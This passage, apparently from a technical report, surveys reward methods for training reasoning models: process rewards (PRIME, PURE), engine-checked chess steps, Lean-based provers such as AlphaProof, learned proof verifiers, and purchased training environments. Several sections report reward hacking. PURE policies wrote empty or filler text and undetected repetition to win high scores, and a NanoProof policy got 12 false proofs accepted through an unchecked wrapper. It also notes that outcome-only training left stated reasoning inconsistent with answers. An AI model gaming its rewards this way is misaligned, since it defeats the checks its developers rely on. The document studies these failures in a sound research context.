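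Labelling every step of a solution takes even more generation. With eight continuations after each of ten steps, one rollout needs 80 continuations. If the steps are equal in length, these continuations average about 45% of the length of a full solution, so they take as much generation as 36 extra rollouts. A run the size of R1-Zero's would need about 426 million continuations. The trainer can't prepare them in advance, because the policy that will produce the solutions to be labelled does not exist yet.

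PRIME avoids the sampling by deriving step rewards from outcome labels. Its reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and its score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and β is a constant that Cui and colleagues set to 0.05. This β is unrelated to the one in the over-optimization curves. Training raises r for solutions whose answers match the answer key and lowers it for the others, so π_φ learns to give correct solutions a higher probability than π_ref does, and wrong ones a lower probability.

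A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score splits into one reward per token:

r(token) = β log(π_φ(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text))

Suppose that, in the solution to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 that ends in x = −1, the reference model assigns the wrong ending a probability of 0.2, and π_φ, after learning from many verdicts, assigns it 0.02. The reward for that ending is 0.05 × log 0.1, or about −0.115. A token to which π_φ assigns twice the reference model's probability gets +0.035. The sum of the rewards up to any point acts as a forecast of the verdict, and each token's reward is the change in that forecast.

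The method may penalize the wrong line, because the outcome labels constrain only the total. It relies on patterns across many solutions. An error that recurs in rejected solutions will lose probability, while a correct opening that appears in both accepted and rejected solutions will not. DeepMind's outcome reward model had learned to recognize correct steps from final-answer labels in a similar way.

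Each round of PRIME works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. An answer key or a test suite scores them, and the trainer drops problems that were too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model scores every token, then trains on the same verdicts.
4. The trainer combines the token rewards with the outcome rewards and updates the policy.

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 230,000 solutions by a larger model. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps of training with each of four algorithms for turning rewards into updates. RLOO, their main choice, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

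| Algorithm | Answer checks only | With PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |

PRIME helped in every case, but its gain with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, was 1.7 points, less than half its gain with RLOO. With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward as answer checks alone in 40% as many steps. After 592 steps, its average was 43.9.

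Keeping the reward model up to date was essential. The team trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra solutions. When they left it fixed, it was highly accurate at first at telling correct rollouts from incorrect ones, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. Reward models that trained on the fresh rollouts became more accurate. The advance training was unnecessary, since a reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy gave better results, perhaps because it learned only from that policy's own output.

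PRIME needs 40% as many training steps as plain answer checking, but each step takes more computation. PRIME has to run and update a second model as large as the policy, and may have to run a separate reference model too. It therefore saves time only if each of its steps takes less than 2.5 times as long as an answer-checking step.

When PRIME skipped the initial fine-tuning and started from the base model, as R1-Zero did, the policy improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suspect that its responses had become too similar. Because its labels come from checking outcomes, PRIME also needs an answer or a set of tests for every problem, as DeepSeek did.

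### Adding the scores or taking the lowest: PURE

PURE keeps an ordinary PRM and changes how the trainer uses its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to reward three small Qwen models.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. When a PRM scores each step, this sum depends on the number of later steps as well as their quality, so a policy can raise it by writing more of the kinds of steps the PRM scores highly. PURE instead gives the lowest step score to the worst step and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit or blame. Developers often use PRMs in a similar way to choose among finished solutions, scoring each solution by its weakest step.

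In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them:

r* = r × exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−r/T)

The sum runs over all steps in the solution. When T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. The table applies both rules to one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution. The last column uses T = 0.1, as in their training runs.

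| Step | PRM score | Credit by summing | Credit by PURE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Summing the step rewards gives the planning steps large positive credit and every calculation step negative credit, even though the PRM scored two of the calculation steps highly. Training on these credits teaches the policy to write plans without solving the problem. PURE's rule discourages every step up to the worst one, much as a failed answer check would.

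With summed scores, runs collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Step rewards did about as well as answer checks when training used PURE's rule. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards | Answer checks | Both |
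|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combined runs used answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, while the answer-check runs used answers for all 8,000. Runs with step rewards also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that the answer-check runs needed.

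The lead of the best result, 53.3, comes almost entirely from one small test, AMC23. The combined run scored 82.5 on it and the other two runs scored 60.0 each, a gap of nine problems at 2.5 points per problem. On the other four benchmarks, the three ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The advantage of combining the rewards looks more reliable for the other two models, where it was about 3.5 points over answer checks even without AMC23.

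### How PURE's policies cheated

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run with step rewards alone broke down at training step 270, when the PRM's scores rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same breakdown in every run that relied only on the PRM. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it rated these harmless openings highly even though no solution followed.

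Another exploit came from the way the trainer calculated the expected reward. An early version penalized responses with more steps, so the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step, which defeats the purpose of a step-by-step reward. Calculating the expected reward per token fixed this.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented the breakdown at step 270, but a different breakdown occurred when the team doubled the weight of the step rewards in a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B. For the first 360 steps, the answer checker accepted no highly repetitive responses. At step 361, it began to accept some long, highly repetitive ones. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

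This failure involved both kinds of supervision. The answer checker evaluated only the final answer, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The team tried to detect repeated text and give those responses zero reward, but the policy produced forms of repetition that the detector missed. Exact matching against a known answer does not constrain the rest of the response. Cui and colleagues had described it as unhackable, which may be nearly true of the answer itself.

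### Sound steps at the same accuracy

Step rewards could have benefits beyond better final answers. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured how training on outcomes alone affects a model's reasoning. Their main test was chess, because a chess engine can check many of the claims a model makes while choosing a move.

They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic examples with a fixed format, in which the model names candidate moves, states what each captures, estimates the chance of winning and then picks a move. Simple code can extract these claims and check them against the rules of chess and the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. During reinforcement learning, each verified claim adds to the reward, and the trainer gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong most often.

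The table compares this method with rewarding only the outcome. It includes a smaller experiment on GSM8K, where the code checked the arithmetic in each step. Consistency means the model's final choice agrees with its analysis.

| Task and model | Training | Correct answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | Then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 72.1% |
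| | Then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| | Then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| | Then outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| | Then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| | Then outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 88.9% |

Step rewards added half a percentage point or less to accuracy but had a large effect on the reasoning. Without them, the second chess model chose the right move more often than before but contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. On GSM8K, 65.8% of arithmetic claims were correct with outcome rewards alone, and 90.5% with both outcome and step rewards.

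These step rewards come from exact rules and a chess engine, so they avoid the main weakness of a PRM, which is that training can over-optimize a learned step scorer. But they cover only claims that fit the prescribed format. Someone has to design that format for each field, and few fields have a checker comparable to Stockfish.

### What a judge in the loop costs

In other fields, a language model that reads the reasoning steps could replace the engine, but Kim and colleagues rejected this option as expensive and noisy. Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose model only to recheck rejected answers, and it still lengthened training by about a quarter. With that slowdown, a judge would have to cut the number of training steps by about a fifth to keep total training time the same.

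That judge had a reference answer to compare with, which makes the task easier. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model with a reference answer resisted reward hacking well when answers were a phrase or a sentence long, but that this did not carry over to long open-ended writing. A judge that scores every step has to read the whole solution, and R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on competition questions from 2024, so a step judge would probably add more than 25% unless it were much smaller than the policy.

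### When step rewards repay their cost

For a developer who has plenty of problems with reliable answers and cares only about final accuracy, the case for step rewards is weak. PRIME and PURE both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and share four benchmarks: AIME 2024, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. PRIME's final model averaged 46.7 on these. PURE's run with only answer checks averaged 45.3, compared with 41.3 for PRIME's answer-check baseline. The two projects used different data and training lengths, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of PRIME's measured advantage could disappear against a stronger baseline.

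The savings in training steps are more convincing, since both teams found that runs with step rewards reached the same level in well under half as many training steps. For PRIME this can be a real saving, because its step labels require nothing beyond the outcome verdicts. PURE's labels came from PRM800K. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier, those labels took at least 9,000 hours of grading, enough time to write answer keys for 54,000 new problems at ten minutes each. PURE's combined run needed 7,200 fewer answers. Labeling on that scale is worthwhile only if developers reuse the PRM across many projects, but a PRM trained on one kind of problem grades harder ones poorly.

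The largest gap in the evidence is how long the benefit of step rewards lasts. PURE used 512 rollouts per step, the same as R1-Zero, and its policy was exploiting the PRM by step 270. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and was still improving after step 8,200. PRIME's reward model held up better because it kept learning, but its longest reported run used about 600,000 rollouts, a ninth as many as R1-Zero's. The published experiments therefore support using step rewards to speed up short runs on small models, but they do not contradict DeepSeek's decision to leave them out of a long run on a large model.

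Step rewards are easiest to justify when people will rely on the reasoning, for example to audit a decision or learn from an explanation. The chess and arithmetic results show that answer checks can reward a correct result while the stated reasons get worse, and more training on the same reward does not reward fixing them. In those two domains, exact checks were available and easy to run. Where the only alternative is a learned PRM, current evidence suggests it is safer to retrain it during the run and include at least some problems with known answers. In PURE, having known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the collapse that occurred with step rewards alone.

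## Formal proof checkers as the source of reward: AlphaProof and Lean

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. A *proof assistant* is a program that can check a proof if both the theorem and the proof are written in its formal language. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned to prove theorems by using the proof assistant Lean to check its attempts, so nobody had to grade them during training. Most of the effort went into translating problems into Lean and searching for proofs.

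### What Lean checks

In Lean, the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and its solution look like this:

```
theorem solve (x : ℝ) (h : 3 * (x - 2) = 2 * x + 5) : x = 11 := by
  linarith
```

The first line is the statement that if x is a real number and the equation holds (hypothesis h), then x = 11. The second line is the proof, which consists of one *tactic*, a command that either settles the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. This tactic handles linear arithmetic. A longer proof applies tactics until no goals remain.

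In Lean, tactics only build a candidate proof. A separate program, the *kernel*, checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. The kernel may reject an argument that a mathematician would accept, such as one that skips a detail. But unless the kernel has a bug, any proof it accepts establishes the statement.

This guarantee holds in training only if the training process runs the kernel. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover that communicated with Lean through a wrapper program, which did not use the kernel to check what each tactic had produced. The policy exploited this gap, and the wrapper accepted 12 incorrect proofs of problems from MiniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate mathematics problems.

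An April 2025 update to the wrapper closed the gap by checking the whole proof after every tactic. However, it also rejected valid proofs that split into branches, because the other branches counted as unfinished when any one branch was checked. Kripner and Straka instead check only what each tactic adds, then run every finished proof through Lean directly.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

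The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, or in other words, that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. Here are a correct and an incorrect formalization:

```
correct:    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
incorrect:  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The two versions differ in one symbol. The correct version uses "and" (∧), so p must be both larger than n and prime. The incorrect one uses "if … then" (→), so it needs only some p for which "if p is larger than n, then p is prime" is true. Choosing p = 0 always works, because 0 is never larger than n and an if-then claim is true in logic when its condition is false. Lean would rightly accept this one-line proof, even though it establishes nothing about primes.

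*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey, separates two kinds of review. The proof checker's kernel determines whether a proof is valid given the stated axioms and definitions, and someone who understands the mathematics has to judge whether the formal statement is faithful to the intended one.

Even standard benchmarks contain unfaithful statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh that found systematic mismatches between the informal problems in MiniF2F and their Lean versions. According to the paper, automatic translation software now makes fewer syntax errors, but harder errors remain, including shifts in meaning and statements that are vacuous or too strong.

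Sometimes the original problem is unclear. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Problem 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website's wording had been vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that it was uncertain what Erdős had meant, so someone had to choose an interpretation before asking for a proof.

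Mistranslating a problem into Lean does much less harm in training than in testing. A proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof, so a policy can learn sound reasoning from it, although the exercise may be trivial. In testing, the same mistake leaves the intended problem unsolved. AlphaProof trained on machine-translated problems, but people translated the competition problems by hand.

### How AlphaProof learned

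People have written too few formal statements to train a system like AlphaProof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model fine-tuned for the job translated about one million problems, ranging from middle school to olympiad level, into about 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 per problem on average.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training loop that followed:

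1. Pick a formal statement.
2. Search for a proof or a disproof, with a neural network suggesting tactics and Lean running them.
3. If Lean accepts the result, train the network to make the successful steps more likely.
4. Repeat with the improved network, which can now solve harder statements.

Looking for disproofs makes false statements useful too. If a translation error turns a true theorem into a false claim, the policy can still earn a reward by disproving it.

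NanoProof follows AlphaProof's search closely, so its published code and paper show how such a search works. The network proposes several tactics for the current goal, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. When a tactic splits a goal in two, as in a proof by induction, the search can work on each part separately but must prove both. The network also estimates how many steps remain, which helps the search choose where to look next. Shorter proofs receive a higher reward.

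Lean therefore checks every step as well as the final result, without step labels. But it checks only whether each step is legal. In a representative NanoProof run, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search had already reached on the same path. One accepted proof used 30 tactics, and a clean-up program reduced it to three. A formal prover has to learn through search to avoid legal steps that make no progress.

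Statement selection helps avoid groups of proof attempts that provide no training signal. AlphaProof and NanoProof both use a program, the *matchmaker*, that gives less weight to statements the prover has already proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved. This concentrates training on statements with intermediate solve rates. With 80 million statements available, the matchmaker has a good chance of finding some at the right difficulty.

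For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train at test time. It generates many variants of the problem and runs the same loop on them and the original until it finds a solution. If the policy never solves the original problem in its attempts, it can still learn from easier variants. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* notes that this test-time training can take several days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

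AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. It solved three, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The two systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, and AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

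Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on a single problem. The systems also had help with the formal statements. Some problems ask the solver to find an answer and then prove it, and a Lean statement has to include the proposed answer, just as the theorem above includes 11.

Wieser (2025) opened a forum thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, in which a reader quotes the paper's account of how the team obtained these answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, working in ordinary language with the help of Python, generated hundreds of candidates that included the correct answer to every problem that needed one. Lean made it possible to confirm which candidate was correct.

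### Where the cost went

Kripner and Straka list the computing time that AlphaProof's developers reported, measured in days of work by one TPU, Google's AI chip. The last column converts this to dollars at the illustrative rate of $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

| Stage | TPU-days | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | $4.8 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 | $3.8 million |
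| Test-time training, for each problem | 500 | $24,000 |

Translating the problems into Lean took more computing than reinforcement learning did. The average for the 80 million statements was less than two TPU-minutes each, or about 6 cents. Having people formalize only the original million problems, at an hour each, would have taken about 500 person-years.

AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took about 19 times as many chip-days as R1-Zero's, although the chips were different. R1-Zero wrote complete solutions, and each answer was checked once. A formal prover has to find a path through many possible tactics, and every tactic it tries has to run in Lean. Kripner and Straka needed separate processors to run Lean because it takes a lot of computation.

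Translated statements, like answer keys, can be reused. NanoProof trained on an existing collection of formal problems, using about 245 chip-hours in total, and solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $500, excluding the translation, whose cost is undisclosed. Seed-Prover, a much stronger prover that builds on a large language model, solves 99.6% of the same test.

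All of these systems also rely on the volunteers who build Mathlib, Lean's main library, which contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. A translator can state a problem in one line only if the library already defines the concepts involved, which may be one reason these systems started with competition mathematics.

By 2026, formal search was cheap enough to try on open problems. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 formalized Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about integer sequences. The typical cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If every problem attempted cost $300, each solved Erdős problem would have cost about $12,000.

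The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's announcement of ten mathematical results in August 2026. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

### Rewarding proofs written in ordinary language

DeepSeek's model instead writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so its problems need no translation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the kernel with a *verifier*, a language model trained to score proofs and find mistakes in them.

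The team collected 17,503 problems that call for proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the attempts:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier was trained with reinforcement learning to analyze each proof in writing and score it. If the analysis follows the required format, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

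This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while inventing a mistake that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and used those grades to train a *meta-verifier* that checks whether the reported mistakes exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade removes most of the incentive to invent mistakes. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But this improvement was measured by the same meta-verifier whose grades had been used to train the verifier.

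The policy that writes the proofs must also evaluate its own work. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-evaluation score)

where the proof score comes from the verifier. The self-evaluation score is high when the policy gives its proof the same score as the verifier and describes its problems accurately. If a proof has a fatal error, admitting it earns up to 0.24 and claiming that the proof is perfect earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate self-evaluation earns 1.

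These incentives reward a policy for admitting an error only if the verifier can find that error. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1. A policy that claims the proof is perfect earns up to 1, while one that reports the error and scores itself 0 earns 0.76. The verifier therefore has to keep improving along with the policy.

### How DeepSeek automated the labels

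As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find. DeepSeek first helped them by running the verifier several times on each proof, so that they could review a list of possible mistakes instead of searching from the beginning. It then automated the review:

1. Generate many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a mistake, have the meta-verifier judge it several times and take a majority vote.
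3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass, give the proof that score.
4. If no reported mistake passes, give the proof a score of 1.
5. Discard any remaining proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give an agreement rate.

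Repeated checking helps when the verifier can detect a mistake but often misses it. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a mistake, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can never detect that kind of mistake, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the procedure will label the proof as perfect. Retraining on such labels could make this failure permanent.

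The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results are stronger evidence than the paper's comparisons using its own verifier. Seed-Prover had also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, with proofs in Lean, so neither approach had a clear lead in competition mathematics.

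Where formal systems use computing for translation and search, DeepSeek used some of its computing to verify proofs repeatedly. For the hardest contest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then ran up to 16 rounds of revision, with 512 new proofs per round. A search could stop early only when a proof passed all 64 checks, and even that did not guarantee it was correct. Later systems have used the same approach. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes one that trains with a learned verifier and passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

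Mathematicians still rely on human referees to check research proofs written in prose. Aarhus University describes a 2026 test, First Proof, in which about 30 experts graded four AI systems' attempts at ten unpublished problems, close to one expert per attempt.

### Step labels from formal tools

Formal tools can also help train reward models for ordinary reasoning. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method in which a language model writes solutions to formal problems and software labels each step. The labels come from Z3, which solves logic problems automatically, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

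Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the task is to decide whether C follows. A solution correctly derives B from A and "A implies B", but then derives C from B and "A implies B" instead of from B and "B implies C". Z3 checks the second step by looking for a case in which B and "A implies B" are true but C is false. Such a case exists, so the step fails. An answer check would accept the solution because C does follow from the premises, and Monte Carlo labels would probably miss the error too.

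FoVer's dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, labelled without human graders or sampled continuations. ORACLE's symbolic reasoning engine struggled because a model first had to translate ordinary language into formal notation. FoVer avoids this by training its reward model on solutions that are formal from the start, but the model then has to apply what it learned to ordinary text.

Training made the reward models usefully better at judging individual steps. Kamoi and colleagues used the human-labelled steps in ProcessBench to measure the chance that a reward model scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. Training raised this chance from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model. When the reward models chose among seven solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose by only 1.7 and 1.4 points.

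On three kinds of puzzle unlike the training data, the Llama model gained six points, a larger gain than that of two other models trained on Monte Carlo labels. The Qwen model gained one point, which was not statistically significant.

The formal problems were simple, with the mathematical half at about grade-school level, so these results do not show that the method can label olympiad proofs. Formal training also made the reward model too strict in places. In one solution, it gave a low score to a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding did not affect the answer.

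### Checking millions of lines

By late 2026, proof checkers were verifying proofs too long for any person to grade line by line. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a system called Gauss that wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning results on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

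Reading those lines at five seconds each would take one person almost 12 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and one person could read it at the same pace in under three weeks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians have a better chance of learning from the shorter version, though it is no more certain to be correct.

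People still have to read the statement, along with the definitions and axioms it depends on. This is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century and it takes only a few lines to write down. Newer research can need more care. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a model wrote the Lean version of a result on another Erdős problem, and the researchers checked by hand that it stated the result correctly. Lean verified the main result, but a sharper bound had only a prose proof.

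Specifications are harder to write for software, because few programs come with an agreed statement of what they should do. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, had taken experts 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things, so the numbers don't directly measure how much work was saved.

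An example in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how specific such a guarantee is. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or establish that the library's output is correct. Freedom from memory errors means much the same thing for every library, so developers can reuse most of that specification. To prove that a library's output is correct, someone would first have to define what correct output is for that library.

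## Buying tasks with automatic graders: the market for training environments

Software developers usually test their programs rather than prove them correct. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests are a weaker check than a proof checker because they cover only the cases someone thought of, but much software already has them. AI labs, the companies that train large models, now buy tasks with this kind of automatic check for programming, office work and web browsing.

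### From a broken repository to a reward

In early 2026, Barber and Denain published, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviews with 18 people at labs and at the startups that sell to them. The product they describe has three parts. The *environment* is the setting in which the model acts, including the files it can see and the actions it can take. A *task* is one objective within that setting, and the *grader* is the procedure that scores the attempt.

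Suppose a Python library has a function `average` that crashes when it receives an empty list. A user reported the bug. A developer then made the function return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and added a test for that case. The library's repository, which holds its code and a record of every change, preserves all of this, so a vendor can turn it into a task:

1. Restore the repository to its state just before the fix, inside a *container*, a sealed software package with the right version of Python and everything else the library needs.
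2. Give the policy the user's report, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
3. When the policy stops, add the developer's new test and run the whole suite.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the new test passes and every test that passed before still passes. Otherwise give 0.

The vendor can check the task by running the suite on two versions of the code. The new test should fail on the broken version and pass on the developer's fix.

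A task can pass this check and still produce both kinds of wrong verdict. If the user's report never mentioned `None`, a policy might reasonably make the function stop with a clear error message but get no reward. Another policy might make the function return `None` for any list with fewer than two numbers. This breaks the function for lists with one number but earns full reward if no test covers them. A test suite also can't distinguish a clumsy repair from a well-designed one, which an interviewed researcher called a problem for grading.

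Other environments imitate software that people use at work. In a copy of Airbnb, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the grader compares the policy's answer with the right one. In a copy of Excel, the grader compares a finished table with a reference table. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* (2026), a Chinese interview, Yunzhong He, a researcher at the data company Scale AI, describes another kind of grader, which checks whether the policy wrote or deleted the right record in a database.

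### What the parts cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000, but this is rare. For comparison, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 pays for five hours of an attorney's time and leaves nothing for the vendor.

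Replicas of websites and applications cost more. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put a simple website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. A single replica can support hundreds of tasks, and a $300,000 replica with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Repositories cost less to set up, and a programming environment often contains just one task.

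A lab that wants sole use of an environment pays about four to five times the ordinary price. The range of $200 to $2,000 doesn't distinguish exclusive sales from shared ones, which may partly explain why it is so wide. These figures are recollections from a small group of anonymous people, many of whom sell environments.

Even the low end is expensive compared with the problems DeepSeek used. At $200 each, the 88,000 reasoning problems listed for R1 would have cost $17.6 million, or 87 times the cost of computing for R1-Zero. DeepSeek avoided most of this cost because exams, competitions and public repositories already supplied the problems. A lab that wants its model to file expense reports in a particular company's accounting software has no such archive.

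The interviewees named quality control during expansion as the main bottleneck. One founder said it is hard to manage experts and check their work, but not that hard to find them. Contractors may submit tasks that a language model wrote, for example, and reviewers have to catch them. Another founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. More money therefore doesn't quickly buy more good tasks, because each new contractor also adds to the reviewers' work.

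### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

In August 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that sells software engineering tasks, argued that labs were paying too little. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what it costs to train on one task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

They assumed that a lab would use each task in five training runs, bringing the cost of training on it to $2,400. They argued against spending only $100 on the task itself, because a poor task would waste the money spent on training. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

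Erdil and colleagues forecast the token count. An attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues on which DeepSeek tested R1, took about 20,000 tokens, while the newest training tasks they had seen took about 100,000. They multiplied by five because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold per year. The price is what xAI charged customers for text from its Grok 4 model. They count this as the cost of computing because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell what those chips could produce.

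The figure of 64 rollouts appears to be a mistake. Erdil and colleagues attribute it to DeepSeek-R1's training, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes groups of 16. The table shows how much the result depends on each assumption. The third row from the bottom uses a lower rate because Greenblatt, whose estimate appears below, suggested that customer prices could easily be three times what labs pay for computing.

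| Assumptions | Per rollout | Per run | Over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
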